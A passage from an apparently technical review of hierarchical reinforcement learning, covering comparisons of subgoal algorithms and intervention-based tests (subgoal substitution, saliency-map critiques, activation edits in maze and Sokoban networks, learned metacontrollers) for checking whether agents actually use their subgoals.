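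HRAC's approach becomes difficult as the number of variables grows. As a rough count, if each variable has eight distinguishable values, two variables give 64 points and 4,096 ordered pairs. Three variables give about 262,000 pairs, and five give more than a billion. HRAC uses a network to generalise across pairs, so it doesn't have to learn each one separately, but the relation it must learn still becomes much more complicated. A partition with 25 regions, the number Ma and colleagues list for Ant Fall, has only 625 pairs.

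These results support grouping states into regions when reachability depends on many variables. They also show that reachability information doesn't always help, since in the tasks with more variables HRAC did worse than HIRO, which has no such information.

The comparison with LESSON is less even. Zadem selected the relevant variables for STAR by hand, so STAR did not have to learn that orientation matters in Ant Maze Cam, whereas LESSON did. HIRO and HRAC are fairer comparisons because they rely on a similar selection. STAR's lower two levels also use the same architecture and settings as HRAC, so STAR mainly adds the Commander and its partition, which introduce a third level and a set of learned regions at the same time. A version of STAR whose Commander chose from a fixed grid would show how much the learned borders contribute, and one whose Commander chose at random would show how much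 its choices matter.

All five algorithms are hierarchical, so the comparison also leaves open whether a flat agent with better exploration could have performed as well. Explore & Exploit would be a natural flat agent to test, with its random goals drawn from the variables that Zadem selected. It might do well in the Ant Maze, which is very similar to the AntMaze of the 2019 study. Ant Maze Cam would be harder. The camera's area takes up 32 of the maze's 576 units, so a goal drawn uniformly from the whole square would fall inside it about 6% of the time. The robot would then have to get there and face the right way, without any reward for doing so. If Explore & Exploit failed at this and STAR succeeded, that would be much stronger evidence that learning which region to target makes a difference.

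## Changing the goal, or the network's internal state, to test what it does

A hierarchical agent in the U-shaped maze could be a *follower*, whose low-level controller goes to whatever region it receives as its subgoal, or a *runner*, whose low-level controller ignores the subgoal and always heads for the exit. The runner's high-level controller has learned to choose as subgoals the regions the robot is about to enter anyway.

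A real agent could end up like the runner if, as in GARA, its low-level controller earns part of its reward at the exit. If missing a target also ended the episode, as in SSE, the high-level controller would earn more by choosing targets on the robot's route.

Suppose that in 100 evaluation episodes, both high-level controllers select the bend, then the second arm, then the exit, and both robots arrive every time along the same path. The two logs are then identical, so the counts and arrival rates calculated from them are too. The visit maps also match. Running more episodes would only add more identical entries.

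An *intervention* changes the subgoal and keeps everything else fixed. Suppose a researcher saves 100 states in which the robot is in the bend and the high-level controller has just selected the second arm. The researcher restores each state twice, once with the original target and once with the first arm, behind the robot, as the target. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

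| Agent | Target | Ends in first arm | Stays in bend | Ends in second arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Second arm | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Follower | First arm | 88 | 9 | 3 |
| Runner | Second arm | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Runner | First arm | 0 | 2 | 98 |

Write do(T = H) for an experimenter setting the target to H. The effect of choosing H instead of another region H′ from state s is then

$$\Delta(H)=P\bigl(\text{ends in }H\mid s,\,do(T=H)\bigr)-P\bigl(\text{ends in }H\mid s,\,do(T=H')\bigr).$$

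For the first arm, Δ is 0.88 for the follower and 0 for the runner. A real agent may fall between the two, or follow its subgoals in one part of the maze but not another, so it is worth calculating Δ separately for each starting region.

Random exploration produces a few accidental interventions, because the high-level controller sometimes selects a target it wouldn't normally choose. But these become rare late in training, and a careful evaluator switches exploration off.

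### Four ways to change the goal

These tests apply to a finished agent, unlike the shadow-agent experiment, which compared how well agents learn. A *substitution test* works like the example above. The researcher:

1. freezes the agent and saves everything that affects what happens next, including velocities, joint angles and any memory in the network;
2. runs the low-level controller for k steps with the original subgoal and records where the robot ends up;
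3. restores the saved state and repeats the run with other subgoals.

The subgoals have meaning in the control sense if the robot heads for each new target. A change in behaviour alone isn't enough, because almost any change to a network's input alters its output. For example, the robot might fall over whenever its subgoal changes.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the low-level controller may never have practised this subgoal from this place. The researcher can guard against that by substituting only subgoals that the agent pursued from similar states during training, and leaving out targets that no controller could reach in k steps. In STAR, running the test at two levels also helps. If the robot follows a new point from the Tutor but not a new region from the Commander, the Tutor is not using the Commander's region.

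A *permutation test* scrambles the labels that the high-level controller sends to the low-level controller, keeping the same permutation for whole episodes. For example, whenever the high-level controller selects the bend, the low-level controller receives "second arm". The follower should get lost, and the runner should do as well as before. A random permutation leaves one label unchanged on average, so the researcher should pick one that moves every label.

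Scrambling the subgoal labels is a quick test, but a drop in success shows only that the low-level controller responds to the labels. It may be behaving strangely because it receives unusual combinations of place and target. One check is to keep the scrambled labels, freeze the lower levels and retrain the high-level controller. If the subgoals direct the robot, the high-level controller should be able to learn the new labels, and success should recover.

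The researcher can also hold one subgoal constant for an entire episode, as Vezhnevets and colleagues did in *Seaquest*. If the bend is the constant subgoal, the follower should go to the bend and the runner to the exit. The follower's behaviour after it arrives is less informative. If it has always received a new subgoal on arrival, it has never practised staying there, so only the approach should count. Holding the exit constant tests whether the follower needs intermediate subgoals. If it reaches the exit without them, it doesn't need them, although it still obeys them.

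The last kind of test changes the layout while the subgoal stays the same. Suppose the exit moves to the first arm but the target is still the second arm. The follower should go to the second arm. A runner that can see the exit should turn back, but one that has memorised the old route will go to the second arm too. GARA's state doesn't include the exit's position, so its robot couldn't react to the move. Moving the exit is therefore most useful together with a substitution.

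If a new wall blocks the direct route to the target and the robot takes a detour, it is probably aiming for a place and not just repeating a movement. If it gets stuck, the reason may simply be that it has only seen one maze. Adding a wall in a corner that no route uses helps to check this. If that wall disrupts the robot's movement as much as the one in its way, the robot is reacting to the unfamiliar view.

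*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) provides a useful vocabulary for such problems. A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the state of the game. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game's state but keeps the feature of interest, such as by mirroring the whole scene. A *fat-hand* intervention changes something relevant that the researcher meant to leave alone. For example, moving the robot to test a new subgoal would be fat-handed, because the robot's position also affects what it does.

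### Saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues developed this vocabulary to test another popular kind of picture. A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over an agent's view that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the network's output. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps, all from 11 papers. Forty proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of these the evidence was more saliency maps.

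In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through it. The saliency map lights up at the tunnel, and a well-known explanation is that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its usefulness. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, so the map depended heavily on location and was poor evidence of aiming. The experiment did not measure where the ball went, so the agent may still aim at tunnels.

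Atrey and colleagues measured performance in *Amidar*, where an agent has to cover a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. They reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, fixed it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less reward, by amounts that varied with the change, mostly because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. So the agent did depend on the displayed score, but the saliency map gave almost no indication of which changes would reduce its reward. They concluded that saliency maps are good for exploring what an agent might be doing but can't explain it by themselves.

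Similarly, a dark bend on a visit map is a good reason to run a substitution test there, but it can't replace the test.

Some later work has tried to make better saliency maps. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network to produce a map for each action, and in six environments it outperformed five other methods on faithfulness, a measure of how well a map reflects what the agent relies on. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of each object on a fixed set of screens and track the totals through training, so any change must come from the network. They acknowledge that these profiles can't show whether the agent uses what it attends to, so they combine them with tests of behaviour. According to Saulières's survey, it is still rare in this field to explain a decision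 by finding a change in the state that would alter it.

*Pong*, a simple tennis game, shows why tests of behaviour are necessary. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that scored well and had sensible-looking importance maps. When they hid the opponent's paddle, an agent could no longer catch the ball. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so the agent had apparently learned to use the paddle's position as a guide. The unfamiliar screen might explain part of the failure. They also used a gentler version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They fixed the problem by building agents that choose actions using a list of readable quantities, such as the distance to the ball, and deleting the opponent's position from the list.

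### Moving the cheese inside a network

An intervention can also change a network's internal activity. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent with no hierarchy or explicit subgoals. Its network, which has 3.5 million parameters, had learned to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top right instead.

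Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent therefore seems to have two goals and to choose between them partly by how close the cheese is.

About halfway through the network there are 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, the high values follow the cheese. To test whether these channels affect the network's choice of action, Mini and colleagues replaced their activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

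The 11% figure makes the result convincing. Both versions insert foreign activity into the network, so the difference of 29 percentage points must come mostly from the position of the cheese. The 60% of cases without a change are only weak evidence against this, since the old and new positions will often require the same turn at the fork.

They also set just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer to a high value. The agent then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step on the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because the probabilities multiply along the path, these values would mean a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of walking a ten-step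 path without a detour.

Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues didn't find. Some squares, especially those far from the route to the top right, were hard to target by any method.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activity in the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If they had tried only the addition, they might have concluded that this activity had nothing to do with the agent's goal.

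### Information that is present but not used

Researchers often look for a goal in a network's activity by training a probe to read it out. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. For example, the low-level controller of the runner from the start of this section receives the subgoal as an input, so a probe on the first layer could probably read the subgoal perfectly, although nothing after that layer responds to it. Even if the subgoal weren't an input, a probe could often guess it from the robot's position.

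Studies of networks that play Sokoban have directly compared probes with interventions. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks are not hierarchical. They have three layers with memory and run all three layers three times before each move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and read only the network's activity at that square. These probes did far better than similar ones that read the board itself, so it is unlikely that they simply computed the answers from the board.

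They then built 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight orientations) for each of two tests. Every level had a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. To redirect the agent, they added a probe's direction for "never" to the network's activity along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for that route's first move. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of about the same size.

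At the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random directions. It pushed a box the long way round in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1%. At the first layer, the difference in the box test was much smaller, at 56.2% against 31.5%. The random directions, which served as a control, worked surprisingly often in some tests, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it. The success rates alone therefore overstate the effect.

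Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder, standard levels and changed one step of the plan at a time. Their edit makes the smallest change to the activity h that raises the probe's reading to a chosen level α. If p is the probe's direction, the new activity is

$$h'=h+\frac{\max(0,\;\alpha-h\cdot p)}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,p .$$

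For example, with h = (1, 3), p = (2, 0) and α = 10, the reading starts at 2. The edit changes h to (5, 3), which raises the reading to 10 without changing the second number in h.

A probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of the effect of editing with it. In the table, the F1 score measures accuracy in a way that accounts for rare categories. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives worked.

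| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next-box probe is slightly more accurate than the agent-direction probe, but edits made with it have even less effect. Box directions are the only plan information in the table that clearly drives the agent's actions. Even when box directions were edited, the agent mostly did not push a box into a position that would ruin the level, which is why the best case is so much higher than the average.

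The network may use the information even if editing it has a weak effect. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a large α made the agent act randomly, while a small one had no effect. They edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the network's activity still represented the old plan. They suspect that this contradiction caused some of the failures. When they stopped editing, the agent usually found a better plan again. Bush and colleagues edited several squares repeatedly, in simpler levels, which may be why they could steer the agent's own route reliably.

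A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that some of these failures came from the probe. The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the same network by hand and found that many could be read without a probe. A high value at a square in one of these *path channels* means a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Editing the channels for the agent's movement changed its action as intended in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the old probe. The 53.2% figure may understate the channels' effect, because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

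They also removed information instead of changing it. They erased only a channel's memory of earlier steps and let the network recompute the channel's value from the previous view of the board, because setting the channel to zero at every moment could put the network in a state it had never been in. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 channels. Erasing the memory of random sets of 37 path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3 points. They found similar channels in four other networks that they had trained separately.

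Finally, the researchers used their account of how the network builds its plan to make it solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They did this by making the connections that extend a path from one square to the next 1.4 times as strong. A wrong account would have been unlikely to suggest a change that worked.

### Subgoals in a network that only predicts actions

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of learned subgoals in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They began with networks trained on recordings of an expert to predict its next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. The recordings contained no rewards or information about the expert's goals.

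The experts had to visit coloured squares in a set order. One environment was a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours and four walls, and each subgoal was a fixed pair of colours. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot walked on a 4 × 4 grid with four colours and one wall, and each colour was a subgoal. Stepping on the wrong colour ended the episode.

The training recordings covered 16 orders in each environment. The test tasks were longer and used only transitions that never appeared in training, so an agent that had memorised whole routes would fail. In the grid world, for example, the test task begins with the pair 0–1 followed by 2–3, but in training 0–1 was followed by 4–5 or 6–7 and never by 2–3.

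Kobayashi and colleagues first trained probes to read the expert's current subgoal from each layer of a six-layer network in the grid world. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Accuracy is limited because the network has to infer the subgoal from the expert's movements, and it can't identify the next one until the expert has started towards it. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the expert kept moving.

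They then tested whether they could control the network. For each subgoal g, they trained a matrix U that changes the network's activity e at one layer:

$$e\leftarrow e+U^{(g)}e .$$

The matrices were trained on recordings labelled with the true subgoals, while the original network stayed frozen. When the matrices were then switched on in the order that a test task required, the network completed the new, longer tasks with a high success rate.

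This control worked best near the middle of the network, while probes worked well from the middle almost to the end. The later layers may gradually turn a subgoal into an action, so that near the output the subgoal is still readable but the network has mostly chosen the action. A researcher who picked a layer by probe accuracy alone could easily pick one too late for control.

These results don't quite show that the network uses subgoals when nobody is controlling it. A trained matrix is much more powerful than a probe, so it might add some ability that the network lacks. Even the compact version for the grid world has about 8,000 numbers, compared with 256 per subgoal for the probe. However, control generally improved when the original network had trained for longer, which suggests that the matrices rely on something the network had learned.

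The next step removed the labels. A second network, the *metacontroller*, learned to produce the matrices by itself. It summarises what it wants the first network to do in a code of eight numbers, z, and a switch β between 0 and 1 decides when to replace the code:

$$z_t=\beta_t\,\tilde z_t+(1-\beta_t)\,z_{t-1}.$$

Here z̃ is a newly proposed code. The old code stays when β is 0, and z̃ replaces it when β is 1. During training, the metacontroller received the entire recording, including future steps, and learned to improve the first network's predictions while keeping its codes simple. It had no labels for when subgoals changed and no reward for switching rarely. After training, β nevertheless stayed near 0 and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the expert moved to a new subgoal.

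This worked only when the first network was frozen. When both networks in the same architecture trained together, the metacontroller usually switched once, at the beginning, and kept that code for the rest of the recording, so there were mostly no readable subgoals.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested what the codes mean by substituting them in the four-legged robot. They let the metacontroller pick codes at random, noted which code was active when the robot reached a colour, and injected that code in other layouts. With a "go to blue" code injected at step 30, the robot reached the goal in 36% of runs, up from 23%. In some runs it turned round to do so, although the recordings rarely showed an expert turning back. In a second test, they asked for a transition that never occurred in training, and success rose from 10% to 24%.

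These codes have some meaning in the control sense, but they are far from reliable commands, since the robot still missed its goal in about two thirds of the runs or more. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the codes came from other layouts and from a noisy random process. The experiment compared these runs with runs in which the robot received no code. A stricter comparison would have injected a code for a different colour, to show whether the "blue" code sends the robot to blue in particular or just makes it more active.

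In the last experiment, a new high-level controller, rewarded only for completing the whole task, learned by trial and error which code to choose at each switch and reached a high success rate. Ordinary fine-tuning of the action-predicting network failed because randomly varying single actions completed the task only about once in a million attempts. A metacontroller that changed its code at every step had a fairly high success rate at first but couldn't improve. For the four-legged robot, the published scores are relative to an expert that succeeded only 70% of the time.

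### Finding which subgoals depend on which

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) use "intervention" in a different sense in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*. Their agent learns which subgoals it must achieve before others become possible. In a simple crafting game, for example, it needs both wood and stone to make a pickaxe, and only the pickaxe earns a reward.

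The researchers supply the subgoals in advance, one for each item. The agent first learns to collect the items that require nothing else. It then picks one of these, say stone, and deliberately collects it in many episodes. If another item becomes obtainable as a result, the algorithm draws an arrow from stone to that item. Collecting stone alone probably won't reveal what the pickaxe requires. Once the agent also collects wood on purpose, the algorithm can discover that the pickaxe depends on both, and the agent starts practising making one.

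Collecting an item counts as an intervention because the agent brings it about on purpose and, by assumption, the item then stays collected. To decide what to try next, the agent can estimate how much each item raises the chance of reaching the final goal:

$$E[X_{\text{final}}\mid do(X_i=1)]-E[X_{\text{final}}\mid do(X_i=0)],$$

where X is 1 if the agent has the item and 0 if it doesn't. This keeps it from wasting time on items that lead nowhere. In a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*, the method learned faster than several earlier hierarchical algorithms. Its graph of dependencies was still far from perfect, with 6.0 missing arrows and 6.3 false ones on average. An earlier method for finding such graphs missed only 4.2 but added 15.6 false ones.

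The graph's arrows describe the game. A pickaxe requires wood and stone whatever the agent is trying to do, so a correct graph doesn't show that the agent collects wood in order to make a pickaxe. To test that, a researcher would have to change the agent's subgoal, or make the pickaxe useless, and see whether the agent still collects wood.

The graph could make a substitution test fairer, though. If an agent without wood receives the subgoal "pickaxe" and fails, the failure doesn't show whether it understood the subgoal, and the graph would identify such cases in advance. The method would need some adapting for goal regions, because a robot that has reached the bend doesn't stay there. With "has visited the bend" as the variable, the algorithm could learn that the robot must pass the bend before it can reach the second arm, but it would draw that arrow for both the follower and the runner.
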